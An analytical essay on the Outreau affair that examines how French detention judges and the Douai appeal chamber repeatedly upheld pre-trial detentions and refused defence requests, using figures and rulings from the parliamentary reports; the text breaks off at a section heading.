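# Why detention judges and appeal chambers failed to check the Outreau investigating judge

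## The Outreau case and the judges who reviewed it

The Outreau case was a criminal case about the sexual abuse of children in Outreau, a working-class town next to Boulogne-sur-Mer in the far north of France. It ran from 2001 to 2005. An investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) came to believe that a large ring of adults had abused children there. In serious French cases, this judge leads the inquiry and must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. Seventeen people stood trial, and courts acquitted thirteen of them. Twelve of the thirteen had by then spent a combined total of nearly twenty-six years in jail.

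The investigating judge could not jail anyone without a separate judge's approval, and three appeal judges could overturn each detention. Houillon (2005), who recommended a parliamentary inquiry in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, counted more than fifty magistrates who took part in the proceedings at some stage. The reviewing judges almost always agreed with the investigating judge.

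### The case from 2000 to 2005

Adults did abuse children in Outreau. The fullest official account is Houillon's (2006) *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, written for the parliamentary commission that heard 221 people about the affair. It begins with the four sons of Myriam Badaoui, who lived with her husband, Thierry Delay, on the Tour du Renard housing estate. In February 2000 she complained of Delay's violence and asked for the boys to go into care. A children's judge placed the three youngest with foster families; the eldest already lived with one. Late that year the boys began to tell their foster carers about rapes by their parents, and by 18 December they were speaking of other adults too. The prosecutor in Boulogne ordered a police inquiry on 4 January 2001. The three older boys, aged ten, eight and six, confirmed the abuse to the police and gave some first names.

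On 22 February 2001 the couple came before Fabrice Burgaud, a young investigating judge who had recently left the magistrates' school. Delay denied everything, but Badaoui admitted abusing her sons and said that many people came to the flat. Both went to jail that day.

Badaoui and several children then accused more and more adults. Two neighbours, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque, confessed and backed Badaoui's accusations. Most of the others denied any involvement, including a taxi driver, a bailiff and the bailiff's wife. In January 2002 one detainee, Daniel Legrand the younger, claimed in a letter that he had seen a little girl murdered. Investigators dug for a body but never found one. Houillon points out that there was no physical evidence apart from what the police took from the Delays' flat. The case against the people who denied the charges consisted of what others said about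 them and experts' opinions on who was credible.

One of the accused, François Mourmand, died in Douai jail on 9 June 2002, after fourteen months in pre-trial detention. In 2005 Houillon called the death a suicide, but an inquiry into its cause was still open a year later, according to the justice minister's letters to the commission.

Burgaud gave notice on 7 August 2002 that his inquiry was complete, and Cyril Lacombe took over as investigating judge in early September. The trial did not open at Saint-Omer until 4 May 2004, twenty-one months after that notice, and eight of the people whom the courts later acquitted spent all of that time in jail. An assize court, in which jurors decide alongside professional judges, heard the case. Two of the guilty defendants withdrew their accusations during the trial, and the prosecution's case collapsed. The court still convicted ten of the seventeen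 defendants on 2 July 2004 and acquitted the other seven. It also recognised twelve children as victims.

Six of the ten appealed. Their sentences ranged from eighteen months suspended to seven years. At their second trial, in Paris in November 2005, Badaoui told the court that the six had done nothing and that she had lied. The prosecutor asked for acquittals, and the court acquitted all six on 1 December. The other four never appealed, and their convictions stand: Delay (twenty years), Badaoui (fifteen), Delplanque (six) and Grenon (four).

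### The offices in the chain

Everyone in the chain worked from the same case file (*dossier*), the investigating judge's written record of the inquiry. By the end it ran to 28 volumes and more than 6,800 numbered items.

The prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, requested the inquiry and then filed written submissions before each decision on detention. He could appeal against decisions he disagreed with and attend the investigating judge's interrogations, though he told the commission that he had not attended any in this case. A different office, that of the prosecutor general at Douai, represented the prosecution before the appeal judges.

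The detention judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*) decided whether a suspect went to jail before trial. Parliament had reserved the post for senior judges. In Boulogne, Maurice Marlière made most of the decisions in this case, and Jocelyne Rubantel occasionally filled in. Marlière called himself an occasional spectator of the case. A detention judge took no part in building the file, had no right to sit in on interrogations and could not free a detainee on his own initiative.

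The investigation chamber (*chambre de l'instruction*) of the Douai court of appeal, a bench of three with Didier Beauvais as president, heard appeals against the decisions of both the investigating judge and the detention judge. The final appeal was to the Court of Cassation in Paris, France's highest criminal court, which checks whether a lower court applied the law and gave adequate reasons but does not weigh the evidence again.

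### A request for detention, step by step

Suppose the police bring a new suspect to Burgaud, who questions him and places him under formal investigation. If Burgaud thinks prison unnecessary, he can release the suspect without anyone's agreement, either unconditionally or under judicial supervision (*contrôle judiciaire*), with conditions such as a fixed address or a ban on contact with certain people. If he wants the suspect in jail, he sends the detention judge a reasoned order with the file and the prosecutor's submissions.

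The detention judge then holds a hearing under article 145 of the code of criminal procedure. The prosecutor speaks first, then the suspect, then the suspect's lawyer if there is one. The hearing takes place in private, in the judge's office, unless the defence asks for a public one and the judge agrees. The code set no minimum time for the judge to read the file beforehand. A suspect could ask for time to prepare a defence, but would spend up to four working days in jail while he did so. Houillon found that nobody in the Outreau case seems to have used this option.

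Article 144 supplied the test. A judge could order or prolong detention only if it was the sole means of achieving one of these ends:

- preserving evidence, or preventing pressure on witnesses or victims, or collusion between suspects and accomplices;
- protecting the suspect, keeping him available to the courts, ending the offence or preventing its repetition;
- ending an "exceptional and persistent" disturbance to public order, caused by the gravity of the offence, its circumstances or the harm it did.

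The judge also had to explain in writing why judicial supervision would not be enough. This is demanding on paper, as those who drafted the public-order ground intended. An earlier bill, in the text published by the Sénat, the upper house, criticised the older wording, which required only that detention be "necessary" to protect public order, and proposed to require an exceptional disturbance that only detention could end.

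None of the grounds listed in article 144 concerns the strength of the evidence. Each is about what might happen if the suspect were free. Article 145 does require the judge to decide "in view of the elements of the file", but the judges disagreed about what those words required. Marlière told the commission that he read them as barring any debate on the facts at the hearing, though he allowed that his reading might be too restrictive. Houillon replied that Parliament could hardly have wanted people jailed without sufficient evidence against them, and that no article of the code contained such a ban. The text favours Houillon, since a judge cannot decide in view of a file without considering its substance. But article 144 still left a gap, because a judge could write an order that addressed every ground on the list without asking whether the accusations were believable.

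A suspect who lost could appeal to the investigation chamber, which had ten days to rule on a first detention, or fifteen if the suspect asked to appear in person. The lawyers could file a written brief with the chamber, though the code made no provision for one at the detention judge's hearing. At the chamber's own hearing, they could add only "summary observations" under article 199.

The appeal of Pierre Martel, the taxi driver, reached the Court of Cassation in March 2004, after the chamber had refused to release him. His lawyers argued that the chamber had recited the general terms of article 144 without citing facts particular to him. They also argued that the chamber had written that his detention was calming the disturbance to public order, so by its own account no disturbance existed at the time of the ruling. The court rejected the appeal, answering only that the chamber's reasons,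 in law and in fact, met the requirements of the code.

### Extensions and requests for release

For the most serious offences, the first period of detention lasted a year, and the detention judge could then extend it by up to six months at a time after the same kind of hearing. The investigating judge kept track of the dates and started the process. Under the case law, an extension could not simply repeat the reasons for the original detention, because the situation might have changed. Once a suspect had spent more than a year in jail, the order also had to state why the inquiry needed to continue and when it would probably end.

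Dominique Wiel's case shows how detention was extended. On 21 October 2002 the prosecutor asked for an extension. Lacombe passed the request to the detention judge two days later, and the hearing took place on 8 November. Wiel and his lawyer wanted it in public, but Marlière refused, mainly to protect the children. According to the written record, Wiel said at the hearing, "I am innocent." Marlière extended his detention by six months.

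Article 148 allowed a detainee to request release at any time, without waiting for these dates. The request went first to the investigating judge, who had to send the file to the prosecutor at once for an opinion. The investigating judge could free the detainee himself. Otherwise, he had five days to forward the request, with his own reasoned view, to the detention judge, who then had three working days to decide without a hearing. When Wiel's first lawyer asked for his client to appear in person, Marlière telephoned to say that he had no power to have Wiel brought from the jail. A detainee who appealed against a refusal could insist on appearing before the investigation chamber, unless he had done so within the previous four months. The chamber had fifteen days to rule on the appeal, or twenty if the detainee appeared, and the same limits applied to appeals against extensions.

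This route changed once an inquiry closed, which in Outreau happened on 13 March 2003. From then on, release requests bypassed the two judges at Boulogne and went straight to the investigation chamber, whose three judges had already ruled on many of the same detentions.

### Requests for investigative acts

The defence, like any other party, could also try to add evidence to the file by asking the investigating judge for a new expert report, a search, or a confrontation, in which accuser and accused answer questions face to face. The detention judge had no role in these requests. If the investigating judge refused one, the party could appeal to the investigation chamber, but under article 186-1 the chamber's president could decide alone not to put the appeal before the bench, and nobody could challenge that decision. In October 2002 the president blocked an appeal this way after Karine Duchochois,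 one of the accused, was refused a second psychological assessment.

Thierry Dausque had no lawyer with him in January 2002 when he faced Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque together. His new lawyer asked for another confrontation on 27 June. Burgaud refused a week later, and the full chamber refused on 25 October. Such refusals mattered for detention too, because later judges had only the file to read, and it lacked the results of any step the investigating judge had declined to take.

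The charges themselves were reviewed last. Under article 181, as printed in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2000-516 du 15 juin 2000* (2000), an investigating judge who considers that the facts amount to a crime orders the accused to stand trial before an assize court. Lacombe signed that order in March 2003. The investigation chamber sent all seventeen for trial on 1 July, and the Court of Cassation dismissed the remaining challenge on 15 October.

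### The "double look"

The office of detention judge was new when the Outreau inquiry began. Until the end of 2000, the investigating judge both built the case and decided whether to jail the suspect during the investigation. The law of 15 June 2000 transferred that detention power to the detention judge with effect from 1 January 2001, seven weeks before Badaoui and Delay came before Burgaud. Élisabeth Guigou, then justice minister, said when presenting the bill that detention required an impartial arbiter, separate from the investigator, who would examine each case rigorously and limit detention to what was strictly necessary. French lawyers call this arrangement the *double regard*, or double look.

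The drafters most wanted to avoid jailing an innocent person, so they required two judges to agree before anyone was jailed or kept in jail, but ordinarily let either judge end the detention alone. This safeguard sometimes worked in the Outreau case. In May 2002 Marlière freed Christian Godard, who was later acquitted, and he told the commission that a long, detailed brief from Godard's lawyer had persuaded him. On 14 August 2001, a detention judge had released Aurélie Grenon under supervision against the investigating judge's advice. The prosecutor appealed, and the chamber upheld the release in September. Grenon had confessed, while Legrand, who was about the same age, had not. He later told the commission that this contrast was one reason he invented the story of the murdered girl.

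The law itself left gaps in this protection. The detention judge saw a new suspect only after the investigating judge, who knew the file far better, had decided to ask for detention. Guigou's account leaves out that prosecutors could appeal against a release order and, from September 2002, could ask the head of the court of appeal to suspend it until the chamber ruled. Rubantel complained to the commission that detention judges now also had to give written reasons for refusing to jail someone, which gave the prosecutor a text to appeal against.

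Before the law took effect, the deputy Abelin raised the question of manpower with the justice minister. His *Question écrite n° 53083* listed the new duties that judges were about to acquire. The list included the detention judge and the right to appeal against an assize court's verdict, which later allowed the six people convicted at Saint-Omer to have a second trial.

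## Detention decisions: how often the reviewers agreed, and on what grounds

Karine Duchochois was the only one of the thirteen acquitted defendants who was never jailed. Like the others, she denied the charges, but she was under judicial supervision from 18 February 2002 until her acquittal. The investigating judge could order supervision without a detention judge, so her case doesn't show that a detention judge refused a request. The detention judges at Boulogne jailed the other twelve and François Mourmand after their first appearance. Houillon found that they also granted every extension the investigating judges sought. Detention judges across France approved about nine in ten requests for a first detention in those years, so Boulogne was not far from the norm.

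Agreement alone is weak evidence of poor review because, as Houillon acknowledges, the requests may have been sound. The judges' written reasons are better evidence, and in many of them a plea of innocence was grounds for keeping someone in jail.

### Time in jail

The thirteen detentions lasted from three months to more than three years.

| Person | Time in pre-trial detention | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
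| Thierry Dausque | 39 months | Assize court freed him, 27 May 2004 |
| Franck Lavier | 37 months | Assize court freed him, 27 May 2004 |
| Sandrine Lavier | Over two and a half years | Assize court freed her, 19 May 2004 |
| Pierre Martel, Dominique Wiel, Daniel Legrand the elder and Daniel Legrand the younger | Over two and a half years each | Assize court freed them, 27 May 2004 |
| David Brunet | Over two years | Assize court freed him, 27 May 2004 |
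| Alain Marécaux | 23 months | Investigation chamber freed him, 7 October 2003 |
| Roselyne Godard | 16 months | Investigation chamber freed her, 13 August 2002 |
| François Mourmand | 14 months | Died in jail, 9 June 2002 |
| Odile Marécaux | 7 months | Investigation chamber freed her, 12 June 2002 |
| Christian Godard | 3 months | Detention judge freed him, 13 May 2002 |

Franck Lavier and Wiel went back to jail on 2 July 2004, when the court at Saint-Omer convicted them. The investigation chamber released them twenty days later to await their appeal.

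Eight people stayed in jail until the trial, and most of their detention came after Burgaud had declared his inquiry complete. Houillon found that almost nothing new entered the file after Burgaud left in September 2002. The law still allowed these detentions to continue. Once the order for trial became final in October 2003, the law permitted another year in jail before the hearing, and longer in exceptional cases.

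### Counting the refusals

Mourmand and the future acquittees almost certainly made 323 release requests, 158 before the inquiry closed on 13 March 2003 and 165 afterwards. Houillon gives that total in a footnote and 363 in another passage, but the breakdown in that passage also adds up to 323.

Two of the 323 requests, from Lavier and Wiel, came after the first trial. Reviewers freed only four of the applicants before that trial, so at most four of the 321 earlier requests succeeded, or about one in eighty.

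Wiel accounts for much of that ratio. He filed 129 requests, all unsuccessfully, in the nearly fourteen months between the close of the inquiry and the trial, an average of about nine a month. Houillon puts the rate at eighteen a month, assuming that the requests from this period were filed in the seven months before the trial. That cannot be true of all of them, because Alain Marécaux filed eleven in the same period before his release in October 2003.

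The record looks less one-sided when counted by person rather than by decision. Of the thirteen people in the table, reviewers freed four before the trial, eight were still detained when the case reached the assize court, and one died. Both counts are accurate, but counting by decision treats each refusal to release Wiel as a separate event, although the judges were looking at a nearly unchanged file.

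Houillon counted the investigation chamber's detention rulings between 7 May 2001 and 1 April 2003 for a sample of seven suspects. The chamber confirmed the lower judge's decision in 60 of 67 rulings, or 90 per cent. The seven were Myriam Badaoui, Roselyne Godard, Daniel Legrand, Alain Marécaux, Martel, Mourmand and Wiel. This Legrand must be the son, because the father never appealed during the inquiry.

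The sample is an imperfect measure of error. Badaoui was guilty, so the 60 confirmations include rulings that kept a real abuser in jail, and Houillon does not say how many of the 67 rulings concerned her. He also does not break down the seven rulings in which the chamber departed from the lower judge's decision. At most one of those can have led to a lasting release, because Roselyne Godard was the only one of the seven suspects to leave jail during those two years.

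### Who asked for a review

Between extensions, a detention came up for review only if the detainee asked for release. Christian Godard made about nine requests a month, and Alain Marécaux and Mourmand made about three a month each. At those rates, the three men made roughly three-quarters of all requests during the inquiry. Dausque made three requests in twenty-four months, and Franck Lavier, who spent more than three years in jail, made one before his conviction.

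Appeals were just as uneven. Detainees appealed in 37 per cent of cases overall, but the Marécaux couple challenged almost every order against them, while Dausque appealed once and Franck Lavier and the elder Legrand never did. The three appeal judges at Douai were therefore never asked during the inquiry to reconsider the detention of Lavier or the elder Legrand. Neither man filed a request between the end of the inquiry and the trial, and neither did Brunet or Dausque.

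Legal help varied in the same way. Lawyers filed a written brief in just over half of the detention appeals that reached the chamber during the inquiry. Martel and the Marécaux couple had one almost every time. The younger Legrand appeared before the chamber three times without any brief. Mourmand had eight hearings there, with no lawyer present at any of them and only one brief. After the inquiry closed, a lawyer supported all eleven of Alain Marécaux's requests, but only two of Wiel's 129 and none of the younger Legrand's twelve.

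Some detainees had no lawyer at their hearings. Sandrine Lavier had none at her first detention hearing, on 29 May 2001, or at either of her two extension hearings. According to the record of the first hearing, she said, "I have done nothing." Marlière recalled that two other detainees' lawyers had missed extension hearings without warning him. Low fees were part of the problem. Alain Guidi, who led a national federation of young lawyers, told the commission that legal aid paid 42 euros for a detention hearing.

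Houillon wondered whether the system of control depended too much on how active each detainee's lawyer was. The figures support him on access to review. They are weaker evidence about results, since Martel had a brief at nearly every appeal and still was not released before the trial. Houillon also thought that a guaranteed, regular examination would have spared detainees the daily requests and letters to the President of the Republic that some of them resorted to. In December 2006 the government presented bills that, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2006), would give the chamber real control over unjustified detention.

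### Denial as a reason for detention

Two phrases recur in the judges' reasons, and the judges used both to mean that the person denied the charges. The investigation chamber referred to a detainee's *regard porté sur les faits*, roughly his or her view of the facts. The detention judge preferred *système de défense*, or line of defence.

On 11 April 2002 the chamber refused to release Roselyne Godard, a travelling baker. It wrote that, given her view of the facts, detention was indispensable to prevent pressure on her accusers, "in particular the young victims", and collusion within what appeared to be a large paedophile ring. One of the chamber's judges later acknowledged that this ruling reused the reasons given in an earlier one.

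Houillon asks how Godard could have done either. The children were living with foster families, supervised by social services, and her face was already well known from the news. He adds that the supposed members of the ring, including her husband, were all in jail by then. That last point is slightly too strong, because Duchochois and Grenon, who was one of the accusers, were free in April 2002. But a judge who feared that Godard would meet Grenon could have released her on condition that she stay away from Grenon. In refusing release, the judges did not say whom the detainee might approach, or why a ban on contact would fail.

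The chamber relied on the detainee's view of the facts in at least six more rulings on Martel, the younger Legrand and Alain Marécaux between July 2003 and March 2004. It gave a slightly more specific reason in one of them, on 28 November 2003, when it held that Martel had to stay in jail to prevent pressure on witnesses, especially the foster carers and social services that had reported the abuse. Martel was a taxi driver who had never dealt with those services, and the chamber did not explain in the ruling why he would threaten them.

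Such vague wording about the people at risk also made it easier for judges to write that judicial supervision, the alternative to jail, would not be enough. Supervision can keep a suspect away from a named foster carer, but hardly from "social services" as a whole.

The detention judge at Boulogne treated suspects' denials as a sign that they might flee. On 4 June 2002 the judge refused to free Mourmand, who died five days later, on the grounds that his line of defence and the severity of the penalty might encourage him to evade justice. Orders on Roselyne Godard (24 July) and one of the Legrands (7 August) gave the same two reasons in nearly the same words. The order on Godard added that she had to remain available to the investigating judge, who declared his inquiry complete two weeks later.

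The judges' argument about the risk of pressure on witnesses has some merit. A suspect who has confessed has less to gain from silencing a witness, and young children are easy to influence. Houillon himself did not want to abolish this ground for detention, because the danger is real in many cases. The argument about flight is much weaker. Someone who has confessed to raping children can expect a conviction, so he has at least as much reason to flee as someone who hopes to prove his innocence.

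Both arguments also tend to assume guilt, which the trial was supposed to decide. A guilty detainee who denies the charges may want to agree on a story with his accomplices, but an innocent one, who has no accomplices, will deny the charges too. A judge who treats denial as a danger therefore counts it against every innocent detainee who tells the truth. The severity of the penalty does not separate the innocent from the guilty either, because it is the same for everyone facing the same charge.

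### The extension of Wiel's detention

In the autumn of 2002, Wiel, a priest who lived next door to the Delays, was nearing the end of his first year in detention. Officials passed the reasons for keeping him in jail from one office to the next.

In his 21 October request to extend Wiel's detention, the prosecutor wrote that detention was the only way to prevent pressure on the witnesses and the victim, and to prevent collusion between Wiel and his accomplices. His reasons were that Wiel persisted in contesting his guilt despite the precise charges against him, and that the victims, "all very young", were particularly easy to influence.

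Lacombe, who had been the investigating judge for about seven weeks, repeated this passage word for word in his order to the detention judge two days later.

Marlière granted the extension after the hearing on 8 November. Houillon found that the written records of such hearings summarised the debate in only four or five lines, always in the same set wording, with an occasional short statement from the suspect. A later reader could therefore probably have learned very little from the record about what was said on 8 November.

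Wiel's sister offered him a home in the Paris region, but the chamber did not take her offer into account when it ruled on 25 February 2003 that he should stay in jail. On 10 March Marlière refused another request for release. He began his order by stating that supervision was insufficient, then cited the same two dangers the prosecutor had cited in October, pressure and collusion.

Lacombe may have copied the paragraph because he had checked it and agreed with it. But the law made the detention judge wait for a reasoned order from the investigating judge so that he would have an independent opinion as well as the prosecutor's. On this point Marlière had only one opinion, because both gave him the same paragraph.

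The paragraph should have been challenged. It named no witness Wiel might approach and no accomplice he might collude with. It also used the children's suggestibility only against him. Someone might already have influenced such suggestible children, which was a reason to examine their accusations more closely.

### Grenon and the price of denial

Aurélie Grenon's release shows that the reviewers could overrule the investigating judge when they wanted to. A detention judge freed her in August 2001, less than six months after she was placed under investigation, ruling that neither the needs of the inquiry nor security still justified keeping her in jail.

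The chamber explained on 12 September why it agreed. Grenon had admitted the acts, had been twenty at the time and had no criminal record. A psychiatrist saw no risk that she would reoffend and described her as easily influenced. At her parents' home she would have no contact with residents of the estate, and the chamber was satisfied that she would appear in court.

Much of this was also true of the younger Legrand, who had no record and had never lived on the estate. Houillon concludes that the only real difference at the outset was that he denied the charges. That may go slightly too far, since the chamber had a favourable psychiatric report on Grenon and ruled two months before the arrests that brought the case to national attention. But the chamber put her confession first among its reasons. The detention judge who freed her did not mention the severity of the penalty, though colleagues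 later cited it against people facing the same charges.

Denial did not always lead to jail, as Duchochois's case shows. But detainees could see that Grenon had been released, and some of the acquitted told the commission that her example had been held up to them as a reason to confess. Burgaud also faced an allegation that he had told Dausque to talk, because otherwise "it's twenty years" for him.

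Houillon concludes that detention seems to have served more to extract confessions than as a genuine security measure. The orders are consistent with that, but they don't prove what any judge intended. Whatever the judges intended, detainees were under pressure to confess. If people who confess go home while those who deny stay in jail, an innocent detainee has a reason to make something up, as the younger Legrand did with his story of the murdered girl.

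### Press coverage and public order

The third ground in article 144, an exceptional and persistent disturbance to public order, gave the judges the most discretion. The code did not define the term, and Houillon concedes that Parliament was in a poor position to blame judges for using it freely.

Judges often linked press coverage to the public disturbance they cited as a ground for detention. When the detention judge extended Franck Lavier's detention on 3 May 2002, he wrote that "excessive" media coverage had aggravated a disturbance that only detention could calm. The order on Mourmand a month later referred to a great media "déballage" (a public airing of the case). The investigating judge used the same expression in his request of 18 February 2003 to extend Dausque's detention.

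By 2003 the case was getting very little news coverage. Houillon prints a monthly count of items about it on six television and radio stations. The count is high in January and February 2002, when the police were digging for the murdered girl, but soon drops and stays close to zero until the trial. A judge who had to find a *persistent* disturbance could not reasonably rely on news reports from a year earlier.

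The public had been angry at one time. Rubantel remembered thirty or forty people shouting "death to the paedophiles" as the police led suspects away. But journalists who followed the case told the commission that nobody protested when Grenon went free, and Florence Aubenas of *Libération* had seen no press campaign after any of the five releases before the trial. This counts against the claim, repeated long afterwards, that one more release would be intolerable, but it is only modest evidence of what would have happened if the judges had freed everyone at the height of the coverage.

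Using publicity to justify detention is also objectionable in principle, because two people facing identical charges and evidence may be treated differently if reporters wrote about only one of them. The national commission that monitors pre-trial detention warned in 2005 against confusing a disturbance to public order with a disturbance to public opinion.

Martel challenged the chamber's refusal of 28 November 2003 before the Court of Cassation. The chamber had credited detention with calming the disturbance and had written that freeing any one of the main suspects might revive it. On this reasoning, the public mood could never count in favour of release, because anger would show that the disturbance persisted and calm would show that detention was working. The court did not address this point when it dismissed his appeal on 17 March 2004, seven weeks before the trial.

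### The other four releases

Christian Godard was the first of the future acquittees to be released. Marlière said he was persuaded by the facts set out in a brief of about twenty pages, though he would not debate the facts at a hearing. Godard had been making about two requests a week, so he had probably been refused many times before this one succeeded.

The investigation chamber released Odile Marécaux a month later, on 12 June. The prosecutor general's office had argued on 7 June that she should stay in jail because she faced a heavy penalty and the national press had reported the case. Eight days before her release, the detention judge had used both of those arguments to keep Mourmand in jail.

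The chamber's two rulings on Roselyne Godard come closest to a controlled comparison, because the charges were the same and a lawyer spoke for her both times. In April 2002 the chamber refused to free her. On 13 August, with different judges, it released her on condition that she live with her brother. The first judges had not checked whether he could take her in. Houillon infers that a change of judges could be decisive.

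The change of judges may have made the difference, but other things had changed too. Godard had spent four more months in jail, the press had lost interest, and her husband and Odile Marécaux were both free. Burgaud had also given notice six days earlier that his inquiry was complete, which made it harder to argue that her release would endanger it. With only one case of this kind, it is impossible to tell how much each change mattered.

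The same difficulty affects every explanation of the releases. There were five releases, counting Grenon's, and each person released differed in several ways from those who stayed in detention, so almost any single factor can be made to fit some of the cases. Good briefs may have persuaded the judges, but lawyers may also have worked hardest for the clients with the best prospects, and Martel's briefs did not free him. An offer of a home helped Roselyne Godard but not Wiel.

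Alain Marécaux was released on medical grounds, because his health had deteriorated so badly in jail that his life was in danger. His release is therefore the least informative about how the judges weighed the evidence. Houillon writes that the prosecutor general's office asked for it, but Beauvais told the commission that the prosecution had never requested the release of any of the detainees.

Houillon also gives two dates for this release, 13 March and 7 October 2003. The October date must be right, because the chamber was still refusing to free Marécaux on 14 August and he spent 23 months in jail after his arrest in November 2001. The order sending the accused for trial was dated 13 March, which may explain the error.

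## How the reviewers endorsed the investigation itself

The judges at Douai also decided whether Burgaud, and later Lacombe, had to gather more evidence, and in July 2003 they decided who should stand trial. These rulings are a better guide to how they weighed the evidence than the detention rulings, which did not have to address it. Houillon's report for the Assemblée nationale quotes the file at length, so readers can compare the rulings with what the judges could have read.

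### What a careful reader could have found

The file contained good evidence that Badaoui and Delay had abused their sons. The case against most of the others was weaker but not absurd. Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque incriminated themselves as they accused other people. Lesigne, the prosecutor, told the commission that Grenon mattered most because she kept up her accusations after her release and had an answer to everything.

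But Badaoui's record as a witness was poor. In December 2000 one of her sons explained that she had once made the boys invent an attack by a stranger to protect their father. He told the police in January 2001 that he had lied, and Badaoui admitted the deception to Burgaud that August. In the spring of 2001 she had sent Burgaud several letters complaining that he always wanted more from her. In one she confessed to abusing children but denied taking part in a "paedophile network". In another she wrote that the more she told the truth, the more he wanted her to lie. A guilty woman might write such things to reduce her share of the blame, but she then accused more people.

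The story of the murdered girl became an accidental test of Badaoui's reliability. On 9 January 2002 Burgaud read her the younger Legrand's letter and asked whether it was true. She confirmed it and described the girl's clothes. On 19 February Legrand told Burgaud that he had made the story up, partly to expose her. A Belgian police report that arrived in March included the French detectives' own doubts. One French officer said that the murder was an invention and that the inquiry was deadlocked, because the children had been interviewed so often that they were starting to make things up. He also said that nobody could rely on Badaoui's statements, because she answered yes to whatever anyone put to her. The Belgian police also doubted that any abuse had taken place at the farm in Belgium where the ring supposedly met.

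This report is the strongest warning sign because it came from investigators rather than defence lawyers, more than two years before the first trial. Commissioner François-Xavier Masson of the Lille detective squad was nearly as blunt in his final summary of 15 July 2002. He wrote that his officers had found nothing to confirm the Belgian connection or a structured network, and that the truth was probably "much simpler and much more sordid".

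The file also contained specific reasons to doubt the accusations against individuals.

| Accused | Accusation | Contrary material in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Roselyne Godard | The four Delay boys named her in March 2001 | One boy said she had done nothing; another gave her a different husband and six children, though she had one |
| Roselyne Godard | Grenon described her crimes in detail in September 2001 | In June Grenon had said that she fell out with the Delays long before Godard began visiting them |
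| Daniel Legrand the elder | Badaoui said he ran the ring and had abused her sons since 1996 | Until October 1998 a large cyst distorted his face, but none of his three accusers remembered it |
| Pierre Martel | One boy dated the abuse to Mother's Day 2000 | Police confirmed that Martel had spent that day at a golf competition |
| Jean-Marc Couvelard, a disabled man | The Delay boys accused him of rape | Police and psychiatrists recorded that he could not speak or dress himself |

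Burgaud sometimes removed a contradiction himself. On 5 June 2002 he put a new timeline to Badaoui, in which Legrand had come in 1996 and then not again until after his operation. She agreed, although she had never suggested such a gap before. Read alone, the June interview made her account seem consistent with the cyst. A judge had to compare it with her January confrontation with Legrand to see the problem.

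### Group confrontations and photo albums

Fourteen of the seventeen confrontations brought several accusers together, and these usually followed the same order. Burgaud reminded Badaoui of her earlier statements, she confirmed them, and the accused person denied them. Grenon and Delplanque then agreed with her, often more vaguely. Burgaud finished by asking how three people held in different jails, who could not have consulted each other, had come to give such precise and matching accounts.

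The written record undermined that question, since it showed the accusers answering one after another in the same room. It also showed that the accounts described as "precise" were vague. When Dausque faced all three, Badaoui placed the abuse in 1998, well before Christmas, Grenon said before December 1998, and Delplanque could say only that it was 1998. Separate jails did not guarantee independence either, because some detainees could read the others' statements in the file.

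At the confrontation over Martel in January 2002, more than two years before his trial, three of his accusers withdrew their accusations. Grenon cried and said that she was afraid of him, then accused him again when Burgaud demanded a yes or no. Delplanque and the younger Legrand stood by their retractions when pressed.

Burgaud told the commission that he had hesitated over the method. He had already questioned everyone separately, and he thought they would challenge one another if he brought them together. Houillon adds that separate confrontations would have meant nearly fifty sessions and longer detentions. That is a fair reason to begin with group confrontations, but it does not explain why the investigating judges refused every later request for a separate confrontation.

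The photo albums had a simpler flaw. The first ones that police showed the Delay boys contained only people already under suspicion, so a boy who pointed at random would still have picked a suspect. Didier Wallet, a police captain with twenty years' experience, told the commission that Burgaud had ordered this and that the normal practice was to mix in strangers. Badaoui picked out Odile Marécaux from four photographs, in which the other three women all lived on or near Badaoui's own estate.

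Houillon selected these items from more than 6,800, knowing how the case ended, and few of them would clear anyone on their own. But defence lawyers raised many of the same points at the time. In February 2002 Frank Berton and Hubert Delarue, who represented the Marécaux couple, asked for the case to be moved to another court and listed nearly two pages of contradictions. In August Philippe Lescène, Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, named fourteen adults whom the same accusers had denounced but Burgaud had never placed under investigation. He asked how some accusations could be true and others false when nobody had checked them.

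### What the reviewers could not have known

The accusers' retractions at the two trials came too late for the judges at Douai. Those judges also missed warnings that people had given Burgaud in conversation. Masson had told him it was risky to keep arresting everyone the accusers named. Delplanque's own lawyer suggested hearing the accusers separately and asking more open questions. Marlière, a former investigating judge, told Burgaud he would not have run the confrontations that way, but thought a detention judge had no standing to do more. Marlière knew of his own objection when he ruled on detention, while the appeal judges would have had to arrive at it from the record.

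### The appeals that the president stopped

The parties made 95 requests for investigative acts. The investigating judges granted 27 and refused 41, and the other 27 were inadmissible or went unanswered, some because the work had already been done. Four people (Sandrine Lavier, the Marécaux couple and Wiel) accounted for about 80 per cent of the admissible requests. Nobody made any for Brunet or the elder Legrand.

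The prosecutor, Lesigne, could also have asked for more evidence, but he never did, and he never appealed against any of the investigating judge's orders while the inquiry was open. Houillon found only one disagreement between the prosecution and Burgaud during the inquiry. A deputy prosecutor, Véronique Carré, opposed Burgaud's request to jail Duchochois, and a detention judge refused it. So a detention judge refused Burgaud a first detention at least once, in a case where the prosecution also opposed it.

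Lawyers lodged about eleven appeals against refusals, covering 27 separate measures. Beauvais, the chamber's president, kept six of them from the full bench. Three of the six requests were inadmissible. He blocked the other three on their merits:

- Sandrine Lavier's request for a confrontation with the Delay children (21 March 2002);
- Alain Marécaux's request for a confrontation with the younger Legrand (7 May 2002);
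- Duchochois's request for a second psychological assessment (31 October 2002).

Beauvais told the commission that he had used this power on the merits only once, over confronting the children. The file shows two more such decisions.

The refusal to let Marécaux face Legrand may have been the most damaging. By May 2002 Legrand had retracted the murder story and told Burgaud that Badaoui was putting innocent people in jail. A confrontation might have placed a clear retraction about Marécaux on the record two years before the trial.

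Jean-Amédée Lathoud, the prosecutor general at Douai, had rejected the Marécaux lawyers' request to move the case. He told them to make formal requests and appeal against the refusals if they thought Burgaud refused too much. Only about five of the eleven appeals reached three judges. Houillon thinks the Court of Cassation would probably have refused to move the case anyway, but he calls the request a warning that the local authorities should have taken more seriously.

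The full bench was hardly more receptive. On 19 June 2002 it refused Alain Marécaux a confrontation with Grenon and Delplanque without Badaoui present. It reasoned that his lawyer had been able to ask every question he thought necessary at the earlier session. That does not answer the objection that Grenon and Delplanque had answered after hearing Badaoui's answers.

### Lacombe's refusals of 4 September 2002

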